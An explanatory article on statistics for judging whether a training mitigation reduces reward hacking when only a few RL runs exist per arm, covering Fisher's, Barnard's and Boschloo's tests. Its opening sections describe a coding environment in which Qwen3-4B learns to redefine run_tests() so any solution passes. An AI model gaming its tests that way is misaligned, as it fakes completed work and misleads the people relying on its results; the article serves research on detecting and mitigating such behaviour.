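# Testing whether a mitigation reduced reward hacking when each condition has only a few training runs

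## How training runs are compared for reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grading program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might learn to switch off the tests that check its code. A mitigation is a change to the training that aims to make reward hacking less common, such as penalizing suspicious responses or providing easier problems.

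It is hard to tell whether a mitigation reduces reward hacking because training outcomes depend heavily on chance. Two training runs that differ only in the order of the data can produce one model that hacks most of the time and another that never does. Runs are also expensive, so researchers usually have only a few per condition with which to distinguish the mitigation's effect from chance.

### A coding task with a loophole

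In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study reward hacking in an environment they introduced in a December 2025 blog post, *Steering RL Training*. They train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming puzzles from the website LeetCode.

At each training step the model receives 16 problems and writes 16 responses to each, 256 in all. The grader runs the code in each response and gives a reward of 0.5 if it compiles and a further 3.0 if it also passes every test. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each reward with the average for the 16 responses to the same problem and makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored above the average. In 400 steps the model writes 102,400 responses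 and goes through the 992 training problems about six and a half times.

The loophole comes from the prompt's statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The grader has its own run_tests(), which contains the real tests. If the model's response defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the grader's. If the replacement checks nothing, any solution passes, and the response receives the full 3.5, as a correct solution would.

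At the start, the model solves about 20% of the training problems, so an honest attempt that compiles receives an average reward of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1. A working hack receives 3.5 on every problem, but the model has to find it by chance because nobody tells it that the loophole exists. In the 2025 version, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses, which is roughly one attempt every four steps at 256 responses a step. Luck also determines which problem the attempt falls on, whether it works, and what rewards the other 15 responses to that problem receive. An early success makes the next one more likely.

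### Runs, seeds and arms

A run is one complete training of a model by reinforcement learning, from one starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) and one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, it mainly sets the order of the training problems, and it also initializes the software's random-number generators. They trained ten runs per condition, each with a different seed. Ten is a large number given that a single run took 8 to 12 hours on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

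*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small reproduction of an earlier experiment on mitigating reward hacking, warns that two runs with the same seed can still differ because the seed does not control all the randomness in common software libraries.

Runs of the same training recipe can vary widely from seed to seed. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the same test-overwriting loophole. For each of eight training recipes, they repeatedly split ten runs of Qwen3-4B into two groups of five and used one group's median time to widespread hacking to predict the other's. The predictions were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the worst recipe, even though the two groups differed only by chance.

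All the runs under one condition form an arm. The baseline arm has the loophole and no mitigation, and the treated arm has the loophole and the mitigation. Published papers use "baseline" more loosely. In *Steering RL Training*, the "RL Baseline" is a model trained with the loophole closed. It is useful for judging the coding skill that training achieves when there is nothing to hack, but it is the wrong comparison for testing whether a mitigation prevented hacking.

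### Two meanings of "hacking rate"

"Hacking rate" can mean the share of a model's responses that are hacks, or the share of runs that ended with a hacking model. *Steering RL Training* reports both for training without a mitigation. The trained models hacked in about 79% of their responses, and every run ended with a hacking model.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines "reward hacking rate" as the share of responses that pass the test without solving the task, an arithmetic puzzle in a code file. The paper also reports that two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning was their only further training. Because these were eight different models rather than repeated runs of one, the fraction shows how many models are susceptible but gives little evidence of how often training any one of them leads to hacking.

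An average over responses can hide differences between runs. Suppose five trained models hack in 48% of their responses on average. All five might hack about half the time, or three might hack in 80% of their responses while the other two never hack. In the second case, a mitigation that stops one of the three from hacking lowers the average to 32%. In the first case, a mitigation that makes all five hack somewhat less often can produce the same average. A researcher would act differently on these two results.

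In the 2025 benchmark's LeetCode environment, most runs trained with a monitor (a classifier or second model that flags suspected hacks) either stayed clean or ended up hacking in 40–60% of responses. When runs split like this, recording each one as hacked or not hacked loses little information.

Counting runs also gives the correct sample size. Wong and colleagues evaluate each trained model on 238 test problems, so five models give at least 1,190 answers. A test that treated those answers as independent would find overwhelming evidence for a difference that came from two or three lucky runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, states that training seeds are the units of replication and that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 independent seeds.

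Counting the runs that hacked works poorly in some environments. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat task in which the model can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The model did this to some extent before any training, so a run can't be cleanly classified as hacking or not hacking. The researchers instead measured the change in the share of responses that agreed with the wrong guess.

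### When a run counts as hacked

Researchers should decide what counts as a reward-hacking run before looking at the results. Otherwise, they can classify borderline runs in whichever way supports their hypothesis.

Wong and colleagues start from single responses. A response is a hack if it passes its own version of run_tests() but fails the real tests. If it redefines the function and also solves the problem, they file it separately, as a correct response with an attempted hack. They then consider a model to be reward hacking at a given step if either of two things is true:

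- the hacks among its training responses outnumber the correct responses;
- the model has degenerated, meaning that its share of correct responses has fallen below half the untrained model's share (under about 6%).

A run that hacked or degenerated is a hacked run. Its onset step is the first training step at which it meets the criterion.

The degeneration clause prevents a mitigation that ruins the model from scoring as a perfect success, although a model that answers nothing correctly is not necessarily exploiting the loophole. Degeneration occurred in only 12 of the project's 670 runs, all with a monitor or a modified reward. The clause therefore counts almost entirely against treated arms, which makes the comparison more cautious about crediting a mitigation.

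Deng and colleagues instead place the onset at the first step where at least half of all responses are hacks. Suppose a step has 60 hacks, 50 correct responses and 146 plain failures. The run has hacked under the first rule, because hacks outnumber correct responses, but not under the second, because only 23% of the 256 responses are hacks. Deng and colleagues also define hacks more broadly, including failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a rigged test function, which moves their onsets back earlier. Onset steps from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

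Run length also matters, because a run that shows no hacking might start hacking if trained for longer. Wong and colleagues checked this for one arm, which trained on easier problems, by extending its runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the final hacking rates hardly changed. They lacked the budget to extend the other arms, so it remains an assumption that 400 steps is long enough for those.

### Three of five against none of five

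In a hypothetical example of realistic size, a researcher trains five models without a mitigation and five with it. Three of the baseline runs hack, and none of the treated runs do.

If three of five untreated runs hack and none of five treated runs do, the difference could still be due to chance. The 60% rate in the untreated arm is estimated from only five runs, and the true rate could well be 30%. At that rate, five treated runs would all be clean with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even if the mitigation did nothing. Assuming the true rate is exactly 60% lowers that probability to 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A sound analysis therefore has to allow for chance in both arms.

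The standard terms are easier to learn when only one condition's rate is uncertain. Suppose hundreds of earlier runs have established that the baseline rate is exactly one half, and a researcher now does five training runs with the mitigation.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the mitigation does nothing. In the example, this would mean that each treated run still hacks with probability one half.

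The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If each run has a 1/2 chance of hacking under the null hypothesis, and none of the five treated runs hacks, the *one-sided* p-value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 0.031, because it counts only results that favour the mitigation. A *two-sided* p-value also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, here all five runs hacking, so it is 2/32, or 0.063. P-values are normally two-sided unless stated otherwise. This is safer because a mitigation can increase hacking, and because a researcher who picks the direction after seeing the data wrongly halves the p-value.

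The *false-positive rate* is how often a testing rule indicates an effect when there is none. If the rule is to declare success only when none of the five runs hacks, the rate is 1/32, about 3%. Many fields accept 5%. With so few runs, the possible p-values are far apart. In this example, the smallest p-value a two-sided test can produce from five runs is 2/32, or 0.063, so the result can never fall below a threshold of 0.05. A sixth run lowers the minimum to 2/64, or 0.031.

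A statistically significant result from a few training runs can disappear when the comparison is repeated with new seeds. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a way of filtering the training problems beat ordinary training by 0.010 on six seeds (p = 0.033). The same comparison on eighteen fresh seeds gave a difference of −0.0004. The first result may have been a false positive, though nobody can prove it was.

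*Power* is the probability that a planned test will detect an effect of a stated size. Suppose the mitigation cuts the chance of hacking from 50% to 10%. All five treated runs then stay clean with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so under the rule above the researcher would miss this large reduction about four times in ten. Failure to detect an effect in a few runs is therefore weak evidence that a mitigation fails.

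A p-value is not the probability that the mitigation does nothing. Calculating that probability requires a *prior*, which is how likely each hypothesis seemed before the data. The result is a *posterior*, which is how likely each seems afterwards. Suppose the mitigation either does nothing, leaving the chance of hacking at 50%, or cuts that chance to 10%. Five clean runs have probability 0.031 under the first hypothesis and 0.590 under the second. If the two seemed equally likely before the data, the posterior probability that the mitigation works is 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031), or 95%. If only one such mitigation in ten works, the same data and p-value give a posterior of (0.1 × 0.590) / (0.1 × 0.590 + 0.9 × 0.031), or 68%.

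*Censoring* arises when the researcher compares onset steps instead of counts. A run that reaches step 400 without hacking is called censored, because its onset, if it ever comes, is only known to be after step 400. Suppose three runs have onsets at step 90, at step 110, and somewhere after 400. Recording the third as 400 gives a mean of 200, but the true mean could be far higher. The median is 110 regardless of when the third run would have started hacking. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to runs that never reach their threshold. This doesn't affect the medians they mostly report as long as more than half of the runs hack. If fewer than half do, the median is just the length of the run.

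## Three of five runs against none of five: Fisher's exact test

Comparing three hacked runs of five against none of five with Fisher's exact test doesn't require knowing how often this kind of training leads to hacking when the mitigation does nothing. This is useful because ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely. The test holds the total fixed at three hacked runs out of ten and calculates how often chance alone would put all three in the baseline arm.

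### Counting the arrangements

Runs 1 to 5 are the baseline arm, and runs 6 to 10 are the mitigation arm. If the mitigation has no effect on hacking, every set of three runs is equally likely to be the three that hacked.

There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three runs in order. Each set of three appears 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 times in that count, so there are 720 / 6 = 120 different sets. By the same reasoning, 5 × 4 × 3 / 6 = 10 of them lie entirely within the baseline arm. The other sets divide as follows:

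| Hacked baseline runs | Hacked treated runs | Number of sets | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 0.417 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.083 |

The one-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. The two-sided p-value also includes the equally extreme result in the other direction, with all three hacked runs in the treated arm, so it is 20/120, or 0.167. *Tests of Significance for 2 X 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984) includes a worked example with two groups of five and the same 10/120.

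When three runs hack in total, three against none is the result that most favours the mitigation. For a less extreme result, the p-value must also include the results that favour the mitigation more. If four baseline runs and one treated run hack, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs hack. Of these, 25 give four against one, and 1 gives five against none. The one-sided p-value is therefore 26/252, or 0.103, and the two-sided p-value is 0.206. The difference between the arms is still three runs, but the evidence is slightly weaker than with three against none.

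### The general formula

Suppose the baseline arm has n₁ runs, the treated arm has n₂, and m runs hack in total. If the mitigation does nothing, the probability that exactly a of the hacked runs are in the baseline arm is

P(a) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, m − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, m)

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. In the example, P(3) = C(5, 3) × C(5, 0) / C(10, 3) = 10 × 1 / 120. The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(a) over the observed count and every higher one.

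The hacking rate does not appear in the formula. Suppose every run hacks independently with the same unknown probability q. The chance that three particular runs hack and the other seven don't is q³(1 − q)⁷, whichever three they are, so all 120 sets are equally likely whether q is 30% or 60%. Statisticians call a test that treats the total as fixed a *conditional test*.

Once the total number of hacked runs and the arm sizes are fixed, the number of hacked baseline runs determines the rest of the table. Ding and Dasgupta (2015) point out in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* that comparing the arms by the difference between their hacking rates, or by any other measure, reduces to a test on that count.

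### Why random assignment justifies the count

The argument with q assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to hack. If the researcher assigns runs to arms at random, the test needs neither assumption.

Suppose the researcher picks ten seeds, shuffles them, and trains the first five without the mitigation and the other five with it. The *sharp null hypothesis* is that each seed would end the same way in either arm. If so, three of the ten seeds were always going to produce hacked runs, and the shuffle only decided which arm they landed in. There are 252 ways to choose five seeds for the baseline arm. Of these, C(7, 2) = 21 include all three of those seeds, because the other two places go to any two of the remaining seven. The probability that all three land in the baseline arm is therefore 21/252, or 0.083, the same as before.

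The logic resembles a proof by contradiction, except that the assumption leads to something improbable rather than impossible. According to *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014), the statistician Donald Rubin called it a "stochastic proof by contradiction".

Fisher's own example was a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In his account, reprinted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), she receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and must pick out the four of one kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of succeeding. But if every milk-first cup also contained sugar, someone with no such skill could easily sort the cups correctly, and the calculation would not be valid. Fisher thought it impossible to make the cups alike in every other respect.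 Random assignment makes it unnecessary to do so, because the remaining differences fall on the two groups by chance, which the p-value already allows for.

If a researcher finishes all the baseline runs, updates the training software and then starts the treated runs, the update rather than the mitigation might cause a difference in reward hacking. Shuffling the seeds does not fix this. The researcher should use the same software throughout and randomize both the order of the runs and the machines they use.

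Many researchers don't randomize. They might use seeds 1 to 5 for one arm and 6 to 10 for the other, or compare new treated runs with baseline runs from an older project. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) calls Fisher's calculation a "quasi-randomization test" in such cases, because it relies on an assumption about the data instead of a known random assignment. The assumption is fairly safe for consecutive seeds, since the numbers are arbitrary, but much less safe for old baseline runs, which may differ from the new runs in many ways. Using the same five seeds in both arms produces paired data, which require a different analysis.

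The sharp null hypothesis is also stricter than the one most researchers want to test. Even a useless mitigation changes some rewards, which changes the rest of training. It could cause some runs to hack and prevent others from hacking without changing the total. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, November 2026) proves that Fisher's test still keeps the false-positive rate within the chosen threshold if the mitigation prevents exactly as many hacked runs as it causes among the seeds in the experiment, provided the arms are equal in size and the assignment is random. For unequal arms, the paper guarantees this only if the one-sided p-value is doubled or, for a two-sided test, the smaller of the two one-sided p-values is multiplied by four. This is one reason to keep the arms equal.

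### The smallest significant results

The best result a mitigation can have is no reward hacking in any treated run. If *a* of the *n* baseline runs show reward hacking and none of the *n* treated runs do, the two-sided p-value is 2 × C(*n*, *a*) / C(2*n*, *a*). For example, five of ten against none of ten gives 2 × 252 / 15,504, or 0.033. The table gives the fewest hacked baseline runs needed for a p-value of 0.05 or below.

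| Runs per arm | Fewest hacked baseline runs | Two-sided p-value | p-value with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | not possible | 0.10 at best (3 of 3) | – |
| 4 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.026 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.042 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.0496 | 0.109 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.022 | 0.0502 |

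Before computers were common, researchers looked up such results in printed tables. Latscha's *Tests of Significance in a 2x2 Contingency Table* extended D. J. Finney's 1948 tables to groups of up to 20.

With three runs per arm, even a perfect split is not significant. Fisher made the same point about tasting tea. With three cups of each kind, a guesser has a 1 in 20 chance of getting every cup right, so even a perfect score would not convince someone who disregards results that likely to occur by chance. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), for example, compares several ways of rewarding a model on LeetCode problems, with three seeds for each. Under one method, hacks made up between 1.37% and 21.09% of responses, depending on the seed, while under another, hacking disappeared in all three runs. If a run with any hacking counts as hacked, the split is three of three against none of three, and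 the two-sided p-value is 0.10.

The required number of hacked baseline runs barely grows with the size of the arms. With ten runs per arm, the probability that all five hacked runs fall in the baseline arm is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 × 6/16, or 0.016, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.033. In larger arms each factor is closer to one half, so the p-value rises towards 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, and passes 0.05 at 25 runs per arm. For six hacked runs the limit is 0.031, so six are enough in arms of any larger size.

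If three baseline runs show hacking and no treated runs do, the difference is never significant when the arms are the same size, however many runs each arm has. The p-value rises from 0.167 with five runs per arm to 0.211 with ten, because three hacked runs out of twenty suggest that hacking is uncommon, which makes its absence from the treated arm less surprising.

If one treated run hacks, more baseline runs must hack for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. With ten runs per arm, six hacked baseline runs against one give p = 0.057, so the researcher needs seven, which give 0.020. With five per arm, all five baseline runs must hack, and the p-value is then 0.048, the same as for four against none. Yates noted that two results with the same p-value can mean different things. With five against one, the mitigation clearly does not always work. With four against none, it may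 work perfectly, but at least one run would have stayed clean without it.

The possible p-values are far apart here too. *Exact inference for categorical data* (Agresti, 2001) gives an example with four observations in each group and four events in total, where the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.014 and the next is 0.243. These gaps make the test conservative, meaning that it produces false positives less often than the threshold allows. They also make the result sensitive to each run. With five runs per arm, reclassifying one borderline baseline run from clean to hacked lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.167 to 0.048.

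### One-sided and two-sided tests

Three of five against none of five is not significant at the 0.05 threshold in either a one-sided test (p = 0.083) or a two-sided test (p = 0.167). The choice of test does matter for slightly stronger results. Four of six against none of six has a one-sided p-value of 0.030 and a two-sided p-value of 0.061. Three of three against none of three has a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.05 and a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

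Statisticians disagree about when a one-sided test is legitimate. *Choosing statistical test* allows it only when there is clear evidence that a treatment can act in just one direction. Few mitigations would meet that condition, because a mitigation can also backfire. For example, a penalty for suspicious responses could steer a model towards a hack that the penalty misses.

*Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* sets the looser condition that only one direction matters. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* argues that most medical trials of a new treatment meet this condition, since doctors will decline to use the treatment whether it is harmful or merely useless. A team deciding only whether to add a mitigation to its training is in the same position.

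A researcher who wants to understand the mitigation also needs to know whether it makes hacking worse. Suppose one of five baseline runs hacks and all five treated runs do. The two-sided p-value is 0.048, which is some evidence that the mitigation increases hacking. The one-sided p-value for a reduction is 1, because every possible split of six hacked runs puts at least one of them in the baseline arm. Someone who had committed to the one-sided test could not report the harm as a significant finding. The two-sided test is therefore the better default for published research.

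Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, recommend treating a two-sided test at 0.05 as a pair of one-sided tests at 0.025, one for each direction. In a 1946 letter that Yates reproduces, Fisher likewise suggests deciding in advance to act on a probability below one in forty (0.025) in either direction. On this view, a one-sided test at 0.05 is easier to pass only because it doubles the permitted rate of false claims that a mitigation works.

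The researcher must choose the test before seeing the data. Suppose the mitigation does nothing and four of twelve runs hack, with six runs in each arm. The probability that all four are in the baseline arm is 0.030, and the probability that all four are in the treated arm is the same. A researcher who waits to see which arm did worse, then runs a one-sided test in that direction, reports a significant effect in both cases. The actual false-positive rate for these totals is 0.061, which is twice the reported p-value and above the threshold. Readers usually can't tell when this has happened. *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in experimental psychology, warns that researchers may switch to a one-sided test when the two-sided one misses significance. If a dated plan names the test, the threshold and the number of runs before the first run starts, readers can check that the test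 wasn't chosen to fit the results.

There are two common ways to compute a two-sided p-value, which agree when the arms are the same size but can differ sharply when they are not. One is to double the one-sided p-value. The other, which Fay and Hunsberger report as the default in R and SAS, is to add up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one.

Suppose six of ten baseline runs hack and none of five treated runs do. Of the 5,005 ways to choose six hacked runs from fifteen, 210 give this result. In another 10, at the opposite extreme, all five treated runs and one baseline run hack. Every other split is more likely than the observed one. The packages therefore give a p-value of 220/5,005, or 0.044, while doubling the one-sided p-value gives 420/5,005, or 0.084. Yates favours doubling, as do Fay and Hunsberger. The main reason to follow them is that a researcher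 who finds a difference will want to say which arm did better, and half of a doubled p-value is a proper one-sided p-value for that claim.

### What p = 0.167 does not show

A p-value of 0.167 does not show that the mitigation failed. It is the lowest p-value the test can give when only three of the ten runs hack, because all three are already in the baseline arm. A significant result was therefore impossible with that total.

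Yates used an imaginary vaccine to show how easily this happens. In a version adapted to training runs, six of ten seeds would hack without the mitigation, and none would with it. The number of hacked baseline runs depends only on how many of those six seeds are randomly assigned to the baseline arm. Exactly three are in 120 of the 252 possible assignments, or 48%. The most likely outcome of testing a perfect mitigation is therefore three of five against none of five, with p = 0.167. The result is significant only if four or more of the six seeds are in the baseline arm, which happens in 26% of assignments.

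It would also be wrong to report that the experiment "found no effect", because the hacking rate was 60% in one arm and zero in the other. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value above 0.05 means only that "no effect" is one of many hypotheses that fit the data reasonably well. If the p-value is below 1, some other hypothesis fits better than "no effect" does.

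A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For three hacked runs of five, the interval runs from 15% to 95%. For none of five, it runs from 0% to 52%, because even at a true rate of 52%, all five runs would stay clean about 2.5% of the time. With five runs per arm, we can't distinguish between a mitigation that cut the rate from 80% to 5% and one that left it unchanged at 35%.

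A p-value of 0.167 also doesn't mean that there is a 16.7% chance the mitigation did nothing or an 83% chance it works, since calculating either probability would also require a prior. Even experts often misread p-values this way. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants in total. They found widespread misunderstandings in every group, including researchers, statisticians and people who teach research methods. Treating the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis was among the common errors.

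A high p-value can also mean that there was no hacking for the mitigation to prevent. If no run hacks in either arm, p = 1, but the mitigation might still work well in training where hacking does occur. The reproduction study *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* raises a related problem with its own runs without hacking. They lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has not yet learned to do anything has no opportunity to hack.

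Yates advised researchers with small counts to report the actual p-value, not only whether it passed a threshold. A fair report of this experiment would be that three of five baseline runs and none of five treated runs hacked (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.167), along with the two confidence intervals. "No significant difference" would also describe an experiment in which two of five runs hacked in each arm, which would be much less promising for the mitigation.

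## Six of ten runs against ten of ten: tests that do not fix the total

Easier training problems might make reward hacking less common, because a model that can already solve many of its problems earns reward without the loophole. Wong and colleagues tested this with three training sets of equal size. The untrained model solves 20% of the hard set, which is their standard one, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. With no monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems hacked, but only six of the ten on the easy problems did. (The hacking also began later on the easy problems, which is a matter for log-rank tests.)

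The hard set is the baseline arm, and the easy set is the mitigation arm. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at 16 hacked runs out of 20, so its one-sided p-value is the probability that all four clean runs land in the easy arm by chance. That is C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845, or 0.043, and the two-sided p-value is 0.087. Barnard's test gives 0.042 for the same counts. Both tests are exact, meaning that their false-positive rates cannot exceed the chosen threshold. They disagree because Barnard's test allows the total number of hacked runs to vary.

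### Barnard's test, step by step

A researcher who trains ten runs per arm chooses the size of each arm but not how many of the 20 runs will hack. In 1945 George Barnard proposed a test that fixes only the arm sizes. Statisticians call such a test *unconditional*.

Each arm can have from 0 to 10 hacked runs, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible results. The result 10–6 means ten hacked runs on hard problems and six on easy ones. Fisher's test compares 10–6 only with the four other results that also total 16 hacked runs. Barnard's test compares it with all 120 others, in three steps.

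1. **Put the results in order, from most to least surprising if the mitigation does nothing.** A common choice is the pooled score statistic, which divides the difference between the two hacking rates by its standard error:

   Z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates in the two arms, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and r is the rate in both arms combined. For 10–6, Z = 0.4 / √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 2.24. Another 45 results have a Z at least as far from zero. In 42 of them the arms differ by five or more hacked runs, and the other three are 4–0, 0–4 and 6–10.

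2. **Add up the probabilities of those 46 results for every possible common hacking rate.** If each run in either arm hacks with probability q, the result a–b has probability C(10, a) × C(10, b) × q^(a+b) × (1 − q)^(20−a−b). The 46 results together have a probability of 3.0% if q is 20% or 80%, 3.7% if it is 30% or 70%, 4.0% if it is 40% or 60%, and 4.2% if it is 50%.

3. **Take the highest of these sums.** Nobody knows the true common rate, and the worst case covers all of them. Here the worst case is q = 50%, where all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of hacked and clean runs are equally likely. The 46 results account for 44,240 of those patterns, so the p-value is 44,240 / 1,048,576, or 0.042.

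Barnard used a more laborious ordering. It starts from the most extreme result and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring result raises the worst-case probability least (Keer, 2023, *Hypothesis Testing in Contingency Tables*). Suissa and Shuster later proposed ordering by the score statistic, and many people now also call that version Barnard's test. The two orderings can give different p-values, so researchers should report which one they used.

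When two arms are compared, Barnard's p-value is usually smaller than Fisher's. *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials* (Mehta and Senchaudhuri, 2003) gives the example of a vaccine trial in which 12 of 15 people on placebo and 7 of 15 vaccinated people caught influenza. The one-sided p-value is 0.064 by Fisher's test and 0.034 by Barnard's, with the worst case at a common infection rate of 34%. Mehta and Senchaudhuri explain that the wide spacing of Fisher's possible p-values reduces the test's power, and that letting the total vary narrows the spacing. Barnard's test also loses some power by taking the worst case, but less. In tables with more rows and columns, such as those comparing several arms at once, that loss tends to outweigh the gain from narrower spacing, and Fisher's approach becomes more powerful.

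With ten runs per arm and a two-sided threshold of 0.05, a reduction is significant under Fisher's test only if the arms differ by at least six hacked runs, or if the hacked-run counts are 5–0 or 10–5. If the mitigation does nothing, the test gives a false positive in either direction at most 1.3% of the time. Under Barnard's test, 4–0, 6–1, 7–2, 8–3, 9–4 and 10–6 are also significant, which raises the maximum to 4.2%. The result on easy and hard problems is 10–6, so it is significant under Barnard's test but not Fisher's.

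### Boschloo's test and the mid-p value

Boschloo's test follows the same three steps but orders the results by their Fisher p-values. With ten runs per arm, 46 results have a two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.087 or less. They happen to be the same 46 as before, so Boschloo's p-value is also 0.042.

Boschloo originally presented the method as a way of raising Fisher's threshold. With ten runs per arm, the next Fisher p-value above 0.087 is 0.141, for results such as five of ten against one of ten. A researcher could therefore call every Fisher p-value up to 0.14 significant and still have a false-positive rate of at most 4.2%. Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so at the same significance level Boschloo's test detects everything Fisher's test detects and sometimes more.

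The *mid-p value* is a simpler adjustment. It keeps the total fixed, as Fisher's test does, but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 10–6 the one-sided value is 0.043 / 2 = 0.022, and the two-sided value is 0.043. Unlike the other tests, it does not guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the threshold. Fay and Hunsberger recommend it when that guarantee isn't essential, because it often comes close to the unconditional tests and takes almost no computation. With ten runs per arm and a threshold of 0.05, exactly the same results are significant as under Barnard's test, so the false-positive rate does stay within the threshold in that design.

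The table compares the four methods on this result and on some smaller experiments. All p-values are two-sided.

| Hacked runs | Fisher | Barnard (score statistic) | Boschloo | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 against 6 of 10 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 0.167 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.050 |

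For three of five against none of five, the results at least as extreme are 3–0, 4–0, 5–0, 5–1 and 5–2, along with their mirror images. If both conditions have the same true rate of 50%, the total probability of these results is 62/1,024, or 0.061. It peaks at 0.062 when the shared rate is about 38% or 62%. No two-sided test gives this result a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who had planned a one-sided test would report half the two-sided p-value, which is 0.031 for Barnard's test and 0.083 for Fisher's.

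The last row matters for small experiments because Fisher's test can never give a significant two-sided result with three runs per arm, but Barnard's test can.

### Should a test fix the total?

Barnard and Fisher first disagreed over the smallest of these experiments. Suppose all three baseline runs hack and none of the three treated runs do. If both conditions have a true hacking rate of 50%, that result has probability 1/64, which is Barnard's one-sided p-value. Fisher's is 1/20, because he considers only outcomes in which exactly three of the six runs hack. At the 50% rate, such outcomes have probability 20/64, and 20/64 × 1/20 = 1/64. Yates, who took Fisher's side, wrote that the crucial question is whether to include the factor 20/64.

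Fisher thought it did not. If all six runs hack, or none do, the experiment cannot show a difference between the arms. In his view, the possibility of such outcomes should not make the actual outcome more impressive. Keer retells Fisher's example about flower seeds. Someone plants ten seeds from a bag to test whether white and purple are equally common. Nine come up, all white. Given that nine came up, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/256. If the calculation also includes the chance that so many seeds come up at all, the p-value shrinks. It shrinks more for a bad gardener than for a good one, so the bad gardener would have stronger evidence about the colour of the seeds, which makes no sense.

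Yates turned the argument into a bet. Five cards are dealt from each of two shuffled packs, and a player bets that the first five include at least three more red cards than the second five. If each card is red with probability one half, this happens 5.5% of the time, so fair odds are about 17 to 1. Suppose one player learns how many of the ten cards are red, but not which pack they came from. With five red cards the chance of winning is 10.3%, with three or seven it is 8.3%, with four or six it is 2.4%, and otherwise it is zero. A player who bets at 17 to 1 only when the total is three, five or seven gains an average of 68% of the stake per bet. Knowing the total therefore helps a player judge how surprising a given difference would be, even though it gives almost no information about which pack has more red cards.

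Barnard came to agree, and after corresponding with Fisher he gave up his own test in 1949. In the published discussion of Yates's paper 35 years later, he calculated that in the case of three against none, the split between the arms carries almost 14 times as much information about the difference as the total does.

Critics of Fisher's test object first that it gives fewer false positives than its threshold allows. In a 1978 paper "in dispraise" of the test, Joseph Berkson calculated the false positive rate of a one-sided version at the 5% threshold when the common rate is 50%. It was 1.1% with five observations per group, 2.1% with ten, and 3.8% with a hundred. A researcher willing to accept 5% therefore loses power in exchange for a lower false positive rate than they needed. The critics also point out that the total carries some information about whether the arms differ. If one arm always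 hacks and the other never does, exactly half the runs will hack in every repetition of the experiment, which chance alone would rarely produce. Yates replied that in such lopsided cases the split between the arms already leaves no doubt.

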